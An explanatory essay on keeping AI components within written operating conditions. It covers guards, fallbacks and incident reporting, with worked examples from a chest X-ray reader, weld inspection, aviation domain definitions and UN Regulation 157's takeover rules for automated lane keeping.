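# Keeping AI components within the conditions they can handle, and reporting their failures

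## Why an AI component needs both a guard and a way to report failures

Hospitals, carmakers, airlines and public agencies use AI models for particular jobs within larger operations, such as reading X-rays, keeping a car in its lane or picking out benefit claims for closer review. A model that does such a job well in most cases will do it badly in some, and its developers cannot list all of those cases in advance. Safety engineers in older fields have long handled the same problem with two precautions. They set the conditions under which a machine may run and install a check that enforces them. Because the check will miss some problems, they also give people a way to report what went wrong, and use the reports to change the machine, the check or the conditions.

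Both precautions rest on a distinction between a component and a system. The *component* is the AI model or function, and the *system* is the component together with the software, people and organisation around it. Writers on AI often define a system more narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining a system as models plus parts such as interfaces and content filters. This definition leaves out the user, and therefore remedies such as training, working procedures and outright bans. The wider definition suits this subject better because a doctor who notices a mistake and has nobody to tell is as much a part of the problem as the model that made it.

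### A chest X-ray reader and its guard

Take an invented hospital that is short of radiologists and buys a component to read chest X-rays. The need is real enough: Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and give an estimate of 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. The products are real too. ChestLink, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, reports without a radiologist only where it is highly confident that the film shows nothing abnormal. (The invented hospital cannot be British, because UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.)

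The hospital lets its reader run only on frontal images of adults, and only where the image quality is adequate. These written conditions, chosen by people, are the reader's *domain of use*, which engineers in driving and aviation call the operational design domain (ODD). The reader's *competence* is the set of images on which it actually performs acceptably, and this seldom matches the domain of use exactly. A film from the day after chest surgery can meet every condition, and the reader may still confuse the expected after-effects with a complication. A sixteen-year-old's film breaks the age condition, though the reader might handle it well. The hospital keeps the age condition because evidence on children is thin. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies, of which only two included patients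 under 18.

A *guard* is a predefined check that decides whether a component may run or whether anyone may use its output. Before the reader runs, this hospital's guard uses ordinary software to look up the patient's age, confirm the view and score the image quality. Afterwards, the guard releases a "normal" report only if the reader's confidence that the film is normal exceeds a threshold. Every other film goes to a radiologist, who is the *fallback*, meaning whatever acts when the guard stops the component. In a car or a factory, the fallback may be a simpler controller or a safe stop. *Abstention* means that a component gives no answer, and *deferral* means that the case passes to a person or another system, as it does here.

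The share of films that the reader handles alone is its *coverage*, and its error rate on those films is its *selective risk*. Coverage in the studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed ran from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a weighted average of 42.3%. The top figure comes from an Indian study of about a million films, in which the reader missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. Disease was so rare in that population that the misses came to only 0.1% of the films it cleared. A hospital that tracked only selective risk would have seen a very low error rate, even though the reader missed a third of the abnormal films. Moving the threshold trades missed disease against extra work for radiologists, and no setting removes both.

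For example, a 61-year-old woman sees her family doctor about a cough and has a chest X-ray. The film is a frontal view of good quality, and her age is in the record. The AI reader reports no abnormality with 99.6% confidence, above the 99% threshold, and the doctor has the report within minutes. If the film had been a side view, or the confidence 97%, a radiologist would have read it instead. This fast loop, from input to guard to component or fallback, runs once for every film.

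The woman has also smoked for forty years and is losing weight. Both facts are on the request form, which the reader does not use. Nash and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan after a normal film. A radiologist would probably have recommended one. The doctor sees "normal" and orders no further tests, and five months later a scan finds a tumour.

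There is some evidence that mistakes of this type matter. In a study of 1,961 chest X-rays, described in a press release by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), an AI tool set to catch at least 98% of abnormal films (98% sensitivity) had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, but its mistakes were more severe for the patient on average. Plesner, the study's first author, thought this was probably because radiologists interpret findings in light of the clinical situation and the AI does not.

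### Why reliability does not settle the matter

Nothing malfunctioned in the woman's case. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under stated conditions. The reader was specified to find visible abnormalities, and her film had none. Safety is freedom from losses that the people concerned find unacceptable, and it is a property only of the system as a whole.

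Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has made this point the foundation of system safety, the discipline of finding and controlling hazards in a whole system throughout its working life. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to AI. The first is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

The "not sufficient" half is easier to show. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The software treated these signals as touchdown, because its engineers had been told that was what they would mean, and shut the engines off too early. Both the legs and the software performed correctly, but the spacecraft crashed. Leveson goes further in *Safety-III*,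 claiming that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability. She gives no count, so the claim is best read as the judgement of someone who has taken part in many accident investigations.

Dobbe argues that a system can be safe without reliable components, and gives AI weather prediction in aviation as an example. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast rarely becomes a hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same tradition, instead calls verification of the components a necessary but insufficient precondition for assessing a system. The disagreement shrinks when we consider what checks each component's output. An unreliable forecast is tolerable because the pilot and instruments can correct for it. A film that the X-ray reader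 has cleared gets no second reading, so the reader has to be highly reliable on those films. The guard's purpose is to limit the reader to films it can read reliably.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why testing alone cannot give enough confidence in an AI component. If a system runs for some number of hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failure is about even. Airliners must keep catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs in detail, but nobody yet understands a trained neural network that well. Engineers can use a guard, a device simple enough to understand, to check that the component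 behaves properly in the circumstances it actually meets, instead of proving that it does so in all circumstances.

Checks and fallbacks add complexity and can themselves fail. Dulac and colleagues recall the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Nash and colleagues warn that in a hospital, a cautious setting sends many healthy people's films onward as suspect, which can bias the radiologists who read them and lead to needless investigations.

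### The slow loop

The woman's doctor can help by reporting the case after learning of the tumour. The hospital's safety team reviews the film, the request form and the guard's log, and finds that no condition covered symptoms or smoking history. It adds a condition that sends a film to a radiologist if the request mentions weight loss or long-term smoking. Some months later, it checks whether such films are reaching a radiologist. This process, from report to analysis to a changed guard, is the slow loop. The change and the check that it worked together make up a *corrective action*.

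The woman's case is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or broke a limit set for it. Laws define narrower classes of incident. If her doctor had distrusted the report and ordered the scan at once, the case would have been a *near miss*, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not, and the safety team would have learned just as much from it. Rather than a report of either kind, the woman herself needs *recourse*, a way to contest the outcome and have it corrected, for instance by asking for a radiologist to read the film.

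The fast loop needs feedback beyond the four signals that the guard receives for every film. Dobbe distinguishes operational feedback from such signals, and Leveson's concept of a process model explains why. Any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The hospital's guard has the goal of letting no dangerous film out as normal. It can withhold a report, and it observes age, view, quality and confidence. Its model is the assumption that these four things are enough to tell a safe film from a dangerous one. That assumption was false, and no number of such readings could have exposed it, because the missing fact was of a type that the guard did not measure. Operational feedback comes from outside the controller, through audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, and people use it to revise the model,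 the limits and the division of responsibility.

The slow loop also depends on what people can see and do. Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, says that anyone expected to catch a hazard needs information that something is wrong, accurate information about the current state in time to act, and the means to intervene. The woman's doctor had none of these if the report did not disclose that a machine had written it. Nash and colleagues propose labelling such reports as AI-generated and letting clinicians request a radiologist's review.

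Leveson's sixth lesson is that systems tend to migrate towards states of higher risk, so a guard that is set once may not stay adequate. Some of the change happens around the AI reader. New scanners arrive, the patient population changes, and performance declines, which machine-learning engineers call drift. Rasmussen was concerned with change in the organisation, where people under pressure to save money and time cut back on precautions, usually without consequence. For example, a manager with a backlog might lower the threshold from 99% to 97%, see no problems for a month, and conclude that the old setting was too strict. Leveson explains that people rarely know where the safe boundary is until they cross it, and that most crossings do no visible harm, so people wrongly conclude that they are still within it.

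Dobbe, after Rasmussen, describes this migration as predictable and therefore manageable. Its predictability is harder to establish than the tendency itself, because most of the evidence comes from reconstructions of accidents, and organisations that cut the same corners without an accident leave no such record. The advice to manage the migration still holds. *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2014) covers signs that reveal the potential for an accident before one occurs. For the hospital, an obvious sign to watch would be a rising share of films cleared without a radiologist.

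The slow loop can itself erode. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Dulac and colleagues trace part of the cause to the closure of a government water-testing laboratory. The private companies that replaced it had no duty to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so the officials who could have acted did not hear about it. Using an AI X-ray reader has a similar effect. Radiology departments find errors by comparing one reading with another, and they have nothing to compare once no radiologist reads the films the AI clears. Nash and colleagues doubt that adverse event reports can fill the gap, because people seldom file them for medical devices, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films.

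### Three ways the arrangement fails

*The limit is drawn wrongly.* The guard works but enforces the wrong conditions, as in the woman's case. This probably happens most often when evidence from one setting is applied to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version had key differences, which pilots did not learn about, and two fatal crashes followed. The same error is possible with AI X-ray readers. In a review, Vasilev and colleagues found that these readers correctly cleared almost every normal film in general screening but only about 70% in hospital patients. The screening figure probably depends heavily on their own study of 575,549 films, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a hospital that set its limits from screening data would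 be taking a risk.

*The guard misses a breach.* Suppose a clerk files a child's film under the mother's record. The guard looks up the age, finds 38 and lets the reader run. Bloomfield and Rushby write that running safety checks against a faulty model does no good. They contrast a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, which conventional navigation can check, with a self-driving car whose guard relies on machine learning to locate pedestrians. If the guard shares the car's perception software, it misses any pedestrian that the software misses. The hospital's age check is like the drone's and is wrong only when the record is wrong. Its confidence check is closer to the car's, because the confidence comes from the same model that may be mistaken about the film.

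Reporting a failure does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, killed and injured several patients while, as Kroll and colleagues recount, overconfidence in its design led people to ignore or discount the incidents. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which its rockets were designed, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. Often nobody files a report at all. Dobbe lists several reasons why people do not use reporting systems, including unclear forms, a lack of follow-up, and fear that someone will use the report against them or a colleague. Because of that fear, aviation and healthcare have tried to separate reporting from blame.

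Kroll and colleagues conclude from Challenger that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. The hospital could apply this by adopting a rule, before it starts using the reader, that one confirmed miss of a specified type sends all similar films back to the radiologists until the safety team has finished its analysis.

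## Writing down the conditions under which a component may run

The invented hospital listed three conditions for using its X-ray reader: an adult patient, a frontal view and adequate image quality. Cars and aircraft need far longer lists, and engineers in both fields have developed formats for them. Most of these formats start from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary maintained by the engineering society SAE International. It defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions that engineers specifically designed a driving system for. These may include limits on environment, geography, time of day, and kinds of road and traffic. A system that drives itself only on dry motorways in daylight has a narrow ODD. Level 5, the highest level of automation in J3016, has no such limits.

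### Parameters, ranges and relations

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into two parts. The *taxonomy* lists the parameters, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and the allowed range of each. The *ontology* describes how the parameters relate to each other. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. A combination of values can therefore be dangerous or physically impossible even when each value is within its allowed range.

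For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) divides the taxonomy into three main branches. Scenery covers roads, junctions and other fixed surroundings, environmental conditions cover weather and light, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own motion. Two companies that follow the standard will at least use the same names for the same conditions, which helps a regulator compare them.

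The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted SAE's definition, but its 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses "ODD" for the conditions for a single AI component and *operational domain* for the conditions for a whole AI-based system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system.

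EASA added the second level because people who choose training data need details that a description of the whole aircraft leaves out, such as a camera's contrast or the blur caused by vibration. A component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, in which case something else has to cover the remaining conditions. Occasionally they are wider, because training beyond the system's limits can improve performance within them. EASA also asks for the distribution of each parameter. Two landing cameras may have the same permitted range of visibility, but if one meets fog on 2% of its flights and the other on half, the same average error rate would mean something different for each.

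These definitions may still change. EASA (2026) opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August and has separately proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

### A worked example: photographs of welds

The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* describes a component that sorts photographs of welds on car bodies into acceptable and defective. Brightness must be between 60 and 140 lumens, the weld may be rotated by up to 10° in either direction, and the part may be shifted by up to 5 mm (about 100 pixels). If a photograph is outside these limits, the component must return "unknown", and a human operator inspects the weld.

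Real conditions often interact. Suppose the engineers also find that the component struggles with rotated welds in dim light. They add a relation that limits rotation to 5° when brightness is below 80. Three invented photographs show the effect.

| Photograph | Brightness | Rotation | Shift | Within the ranges? | Within the ranges and the relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4° | 2 mm | Yes | Yes |
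| B | 150 | 0° | 1 mm | No | No |
| C | 65 | 9° | 4 mm | Yes | No |

The three ranges form a box, and the dim part is a quarter of it. The relation halves the permitted rotation in that part, which removes an eighth of the box. Ranges alone cannot exclude these cases without also excluding brightly lit welds at the same angles.

Even this small specification has gaps. It lists blur as a parameter but describes the level only as one that "can be variable", so no amount of blur puts a photograph outside the domain. The lumen measures the light a source gives off, which leaves open how to measure it in an image. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, uses the same example but gives the rotation limit as 30° either way. The page it cites, Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, gives 10°,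 so a guard built from the Alstom paper would accept three times the range of angles.

One entrant in that challenge asked the organisers whether certain sample images counted as inside or outside the domain. In a related answer, Confiance AI said it had chosen test images that a human could classify without ambiguity, with clear images for inside the domain and images with severely low visibility for outside. This makes the scoring fair, but it leaves out borderline images, where a written limit is hardest to apply.

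### Domains written by experts

Experts usually write the operational design domain (ODD) early in development, before there is much data. Werner and colleagues set out five steps for aviation. The developers first describe who will use the system, for which tasks, and what happens in several scenarios, including some in which the system is outside its conditions. They then tabulate the operational domain of the whole system, and break the system down into functions to find those that an AI component will perform. Next they write the component's ODD, which helps them choose the model's inputs. Werner and colleagues applied the steps to a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than others had written for the same use. The extra detail helps only if the added parameters affect how well the component works.

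In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta give typical parameters for an aircraft component: an altitude range, lighting, rain, snow and fog, a permitted area, and a time window such as 10 am to 2 pm. The time window is easy to check, but it only approximates daylight, so a dark thunderstorm at noon would pass that check. They propose simulating conditions inside the domain and at its edges, and using the results to refine the parameters.

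Some gaps will remain. Stefani (2026), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that EASA asks applicants to show that the operational design domain (ODD) is complete, meaning that they have verified the system across all the relevant conditions it might encounter. In practice, an ODD is often "a mere list", which does not show how much of those conditions anyone has tested.

To check whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which turns the domain into a grid of boxes, and counting the recordings in each box. Ten intervals for each of the three weld parameters give 1,000 boxes. The Renault dataset has about 114,000 photographs, of which 1.4% show defects, so an even spread would put about 114 photographs in each box, but only one or two of defective welds. Adding blur as a fourth parameter makes 10,000 boxes, most of them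 without a single defective weld. With six parameters, there are more boxes than photographs. EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement, case by case.

### Domains derived from data

Relations between conditions are harder to write down than ranges. Christensen and colleagues, also at the DLR, consider some relations almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather. Their method instead builds the domain from recorded conditions.

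Each recorded condition becomes an *anchor*, a point whose coordinates are the parameter values. For the weld inspector, these would be brightness, rotation and shift. Every anchor contributes a local affinity, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Here x is the condition to be judged, xᵢ is the anchor, and the matrix Σᵢ sets how far the anchor's influence reaches along each parameter. The local affinity is 1 at the anchor itself, about 0.61 at a distance of one width and about 0.14 at two. The affinities of all N anchors then combine into one:

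α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two anchors with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the local affinities were probabilities of independent events, the formula would give the chance that at least one of the events happens. The result never exceeds 1, however many anchors are combined.

The algorithm sets the widths from the data, using the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. In densely recorded regions, an anchor's width can reach √(ln N) times that median for N anchors, or about 2.6 times for a thousand. Isolated anchors get much narrower curves, so one odd recording cannot add a large region to the permitted conditions.

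A condition belongs to the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the recordings and choose what share of conditions within the domain they will accept wrongly excluding, say 10%. The algorithm picks a threshold that about 90% of the held-back recordings reach. If future conditions within the domain come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, the threshold will wrongly exclude at most about 10% of them. Engineers who also have recordings of conditions they want to keep out can set a maximum affinity for those points, below the threshold. The algorithm repeatedly finds the point that exceeds this maximum by the most and shrinks the curve that contributes most to its affinity, until every such point is below the maximum.

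Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around the data points. They measured overlap, the area shared by the estimated and true domains divided by the area they cover together. On a domain made of two separate blobs, the kernel method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488. On a banana-shaped domain, they scored 0.775 and 0.338. On a ring, the two were about equal (0.892 and 0.898), but the hull's errors lay in the hole in the middle, while the kernel method's formed a thin margin around the true edge. The kernel method was no more accurate than better statistical methods, but stayed within about 0.015 of the best on a standard score. Its advantage for certification is that the same recordings always produce the same domain, regardless of their order.

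They also tried it on preliminary versions of the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, a system under development that helps pilots avoid collisions. The recordings gave 622,110 anchors for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. For each part, the researchers generated a million test conditions and compared the method's results with a known domain. More than 99% of the conditions it admitted were truly inside, whereas admitting every condition would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. But with the budget set at 10%, the method admitted only 59% of the conditions truly inside the vertical domain and 46% of those truly inside the horizontal one.

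The 10% budget is compatible with the much larger losses because it covers only future conditions that resemble the recordings, and the recordings did not include large parts of the known domain. A guard built this way would be cautious and would hand many harmless situations to the fallback.

In another experiment on the vertical part, the researchers marked one region as forbidden. The convex hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of held-out points from that region, and the kernel method admitted 4.2%. When the researchers gave the kernel method the region's recorded points to exclude, it admitted only 0.55%. The method gives no such assurance about dangerous regions that nobody has recorded.

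Sparse data in several dimensions caused more trouble. On an artificial domain with five parameters, the standard widths and a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an overlap with the true domain of at most 0.029, while narrower widths reached 0.591. Calibrating the threshold kept the rate of wrongful exclusions on target, but the region at any fixed threshold still depended heavily on the widths. A driving domain may need many more than five parameters.

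The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the domain shows where recordings are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots or drivers often did something dangerous without consequence, the domain would include that dangerous condition. The researchers have not tested the method when conditions change between development and use, or when recordings are mislabelled. They offer it as support for expert judgement, and it depends on experts to choose the parameters, the budget and the limit for forbidden points.

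The paper also proposes calling two ODDs similar when they generate the same set of outputs, apart from sets of inputs with no volume. This definition seems too loose for a guard. The weld inspector has two verdicts, and both would occur with a rotation limit of 10° or 30°, so the two domains would count as similar. Christensen and colleagues leave refinements that weigh how often outputs occur, or how hazardous they are, to future work.

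### Medical devices and general-purpose models

Medical regulators rely on a prose statement of these conditions. In the United States, a manufacturer declares a device's *intended use*, or general purpose, and its *indications for use*, which name the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Its indications covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with that disease, and specified a single camera model. These limits define a domain of use, although regulators don't call it an ODD. The EU's AI Act similarly defines an AI system's intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use.

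An intended-use statement mainly restricts what the manufacturer may claim and sell. American doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its indications when they judge that a patient needs it, so the statement does not stop the device from running in those cases. A hospital that wants a limit enforced has to build it into the guard.

Developers of general-purpose models publish two other kinds of document. A *usage policy* lists forbidden uses, such as developing weapons, and leaves most others open, whereas an ODD lists what is allowed and excludes everything else. A *system card* accompanies a new model and reports the developer's tests, the risks they revealed and the safeguards in place. It may report that a model answers medical questions well on a certain test, but this does not establish for which patients, languages or clinics the answers are good enough to act on.

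In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that assessing the risks of general models is intractable without a defined operating envelope, because the models have too many applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf proposed an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems in general, with its own taxonomy, so that assessors could rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard within a chosen application. One example in the paper is biased text from a language model, with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. That figure is hard to interpret until someone specifies whether the model is sorting job applications or doing something with lower stakes.

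Lefebvre Renard and colleagues proposed in 2026 that all uses of AI should have ODDs. They argue that ODD standards already exist for driving, and that the purposes a 2025 German rail specification gives for ODDs would suit any AI system. One of these purposes is to identify which sensors or data can show that a system has left its domain, which is similar to how data scientists already check for drift. The proposal is an argument by analogy and has not been tested by experiment. They acknowledge that although detecting drift is feasible, the ODD may have to change if the model then needs retraining, which is slow and expensive.

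The analogy holds best once somebody has narrowed the task. An insurer that uses a general model to answer questions about home policies can list the languages, products and types of request its assistant may handle, and use filters and permissions to enforce some of these limits. The model's developer cannot write such a list for every customer.

### Whether the conditions can be written down at all

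The main objection to writing down these conditions is that people choose machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify. Renault wants a trained model because nobody can write a formula that separates sound welds from defective ones pixel by pixel. If engineers could list every circumstance that affects the answer, they might not need the model. On this view, the written domain will be least complete for the components that most need one.

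Describing the conditions for a task is often much easier than describing the task. Renault's engineers can set limits on brightness and rotation without knowing how to recognise a crack. This works well in a factory, where the camera is fixed and the company controls the lights, but less well on a public road. EASA accepts that some parameters for computer vision, such as weather or the structure of the airspace, must be defined by meaning rather than by number, so two people may disagree about whether an image shows light fog.

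A second reply is to learn the domain from data, but the kernel method learns ranges and relations only for parameters that somebody has chosen. Given only age, view and image quality, it would have placed the film of the hospital's long-term smoker well inside the domain.

EASA calls such a case a *novelty*, meaning an input that falls inside the ODD under the existing parameters but would fall outside it if correctly described with at least one more. EASA expects engineers to analyse novelties and update the ODD under a set policy. This is a sensible answer to the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand that applicants demonstrate completeness before approval. Engineers can show that their data covers the listed parameters, but they have no comparable test for whether the list is missing one.

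So the objection is a good reason to reject any claim that a written domain is complete, but a much weaker reason not to write one. A guard that rejects photographs too dark to judge prevents those mistakes even if it misses others. However, an incomplete list does not justify running the component without any other protection. EASA's 2024 paper is cautious and initially accepts machine-learning components only if they contain no items at the highest assurance levels, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

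## Checking the conditions in operation and handing over when they fail

A written domain protects people only if software compares it with actual conditions and acts when they fall outside it. This is easier for the hospital's guard, because a film that fails a check can wait for a radiologist. A car on a motorway has to keep driving while somebody takes over, so its guard must detect trouble early and check whether anyone is ready.

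*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains some of the most detailed public rules for checking operating conditions and handing over control when they fail. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Driver assistance systems are much more common, and the European rules on them, published on EUR-Lex, leave the driver responsible throughout.

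The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the EU, Japan and the UK but not the United States. The current text comes from amendments that took effect in January 2023 and raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-rules site GlobalAutoRegs, lists four supplements that the UN's vehicle forum adopted between March 2023 and June 2025. They cover lane changes, electromagnetic interference and the system's status after an engine restart, among other things, but not the list of activation conditions.

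### Five states, from unavailable to fallback

| State | What the system measures | What triggers a change | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Driver, road, weather, faults, data recorder | Every condition holds | The driver may switch the system on |
| Available | The same conditions | The driver deliberately switches it on | The system drives |
| Active | The same conditions, plus traffic | A condition fails, or a known endpoint approaches | The system asks the driver to take over |
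| Leaving the domain | The driver's hands and attention | The driver takes over, or ten seconds pass without a response | Manual driving, or the fallback |
| Fallback | Traffic, lane markings, places to stop | The car stops, or the driver takes over | The system switches off |

Under Regulation 157, the system is unavailable unless several conditions all hold. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must have no fault that affects safe operation and must pass a self-check, for example by having detected an object at its declared sensor range since the car started. A data recorder must also be working, so that investigators can establish whether the car or the driver was in control.

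The driver condition ensures that a fallback exists, and the recorder condition ensures that the slow loop will have evidence. Neither concerns how well the component drives. The weather condition is the vaguest, requiring only that "environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation". The regulation gives no figure for rain or fog, so this check depends on how well the manufacturer has defined the domain.

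In the *available* state, the system does not steer until the driver acts. If the driver tries to switch it on and a condition fails, the car must show that the system has not switched on, because a driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering is in more danger than one who knows that it is not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises draft UN guidance for newer systems. A diagram in that guidance places "available" inside a standby state, in which the software may already be checking whether the car is within its domain.

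Once active, the system drives and keeps checking the same conditions. It must detect at least two separate signs of the driver's availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it asks the driver to take over. It makes the same request if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

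*Leaving the domain.* The request for the driver to take over is called a transition demand. While it is active, the car keeps driving and any film or game on its built-in screens stops. The warning must escalate within four seconds and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver has not responded, the fallback can begin ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it can begin immediately.

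When the system must request a takeover depends on whether the problem was predictable. For a known endpoint such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², the usual upper limit for this stop, so the request must start at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres are enough. For an unforeseen event, such as a fallen load or the kind of road works that preceded Waymo's pause in driverless freeway rides in November 2026, the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. If the problem is only 100 metres ahead, the component has to handle it before a driver could take over.

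The regulation calls the fallback a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car slows with its hazard lights on and stops in the least dangerous place it can reach. Manufacturers may offer speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during this manoeuvre, since stopping in a fast lane would create a new hazard. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and stays off until the next engine start. When it hands control back, the system also may not switch automatically to a weaker form of steering assistance, which could leave the driver unsure who is steering.

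Broader rules will soon apply alongside these. In June 2026 the same forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems in general, and late amendments changed its fallback requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A companion text requires manufacturers to describe the domain and requires the system to give immediate feedback on whether activation succeeded (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The forum expects to vote on the accompanying guidance in March 2027.

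### A margin at the boundary

A guard with a single limit can switch a component off and on repeatedly when readings stay near that limit. Suppose that a drone component may run only above 20 metres, and that the drone is hovering at about that height in a light wind. Successive altitude readings of 20.6, 19.8, 20.3, 19.7, 20.4, 19.9, 22, 24 and 25.5 metres would switch the component off three times and back on three times. Each change may hand control to a pilot or to another component, and each handover carries risk.

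The usual fix is to set two limits. The guard switches the component off below 20 metres and allows it back on only above 25. The same readings then produce two changes. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and household thermostats use it for the same reason. The gap has to be wider than the sensor's noise and the drone's normal changes in height. The drawback is that the component stays off between 20 and 25 metres on the way up, although it could run there. For conditions such as rain, a time limit may work better, so that the component restarts only after, for example, ten minutes without rain.

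The rule in Regulation 157 that a system stays off until the next engine start is an extreme version of the same idea. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded version for AI agents that run business operations. One breach of a hard threshold narrows what the agent may do, repeated breaches make it revert to a conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a person to authorise each commitment. The article advises operators to set the thresholds by weighing missed detections against false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload, and to log the state, trigger, action and reason each time. It is a conceptual article, so the scheme still needs a trial.

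### Turning a written domain into a monitor

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues show how engineers at the German Aerospace Center turned a domain into a program that checks whether the system is operating within it. Their component uses a drone's onboard camera to look for people on its landing spot. The engineers defined the domain by the conditions in which they recorded the training images: altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and a tilt of no more than 10° in any direction. People look too small in images taken above 50 metres and too big in those taken below 20.

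The conversion has three steps. First, the engineers enter the parameters in a modelling tool, which exports a structured text file with an upper and a lower bound for each. They can add warning bounds inside the limits, in this example at 25 and 45 metres. A second program then translates every bound into RTLola, a language for stating conditions on streams of sensor data. Each condition becomes a *trigger*, for example one that fires whenever the altitude falls below the lower bound. Finally, a person matches each parameter to a column in the drone's log, because the log uses different names.

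A mistake in this last step could disable the guard. The domain gives altitude in metres above the ground, but the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. In the published example, the limits of 20 and 50 metres have become 200 and 230, which implies that the ground was 180 metres above sea level. If the drone flew at a site 30 metres higher without a new offset, a monitor with those limits would accept flight between 10 metres below the ground and 20 metres above it. The engineers suggest that the monitor could instead take the first altitude in each log as zero.

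The file matched to tilt records *setpoints*, the angles that the autopilot commanded. In a gust, the drone's actual angle may be quite different, and a monitor that reads only the setpoints would not detect the difference.

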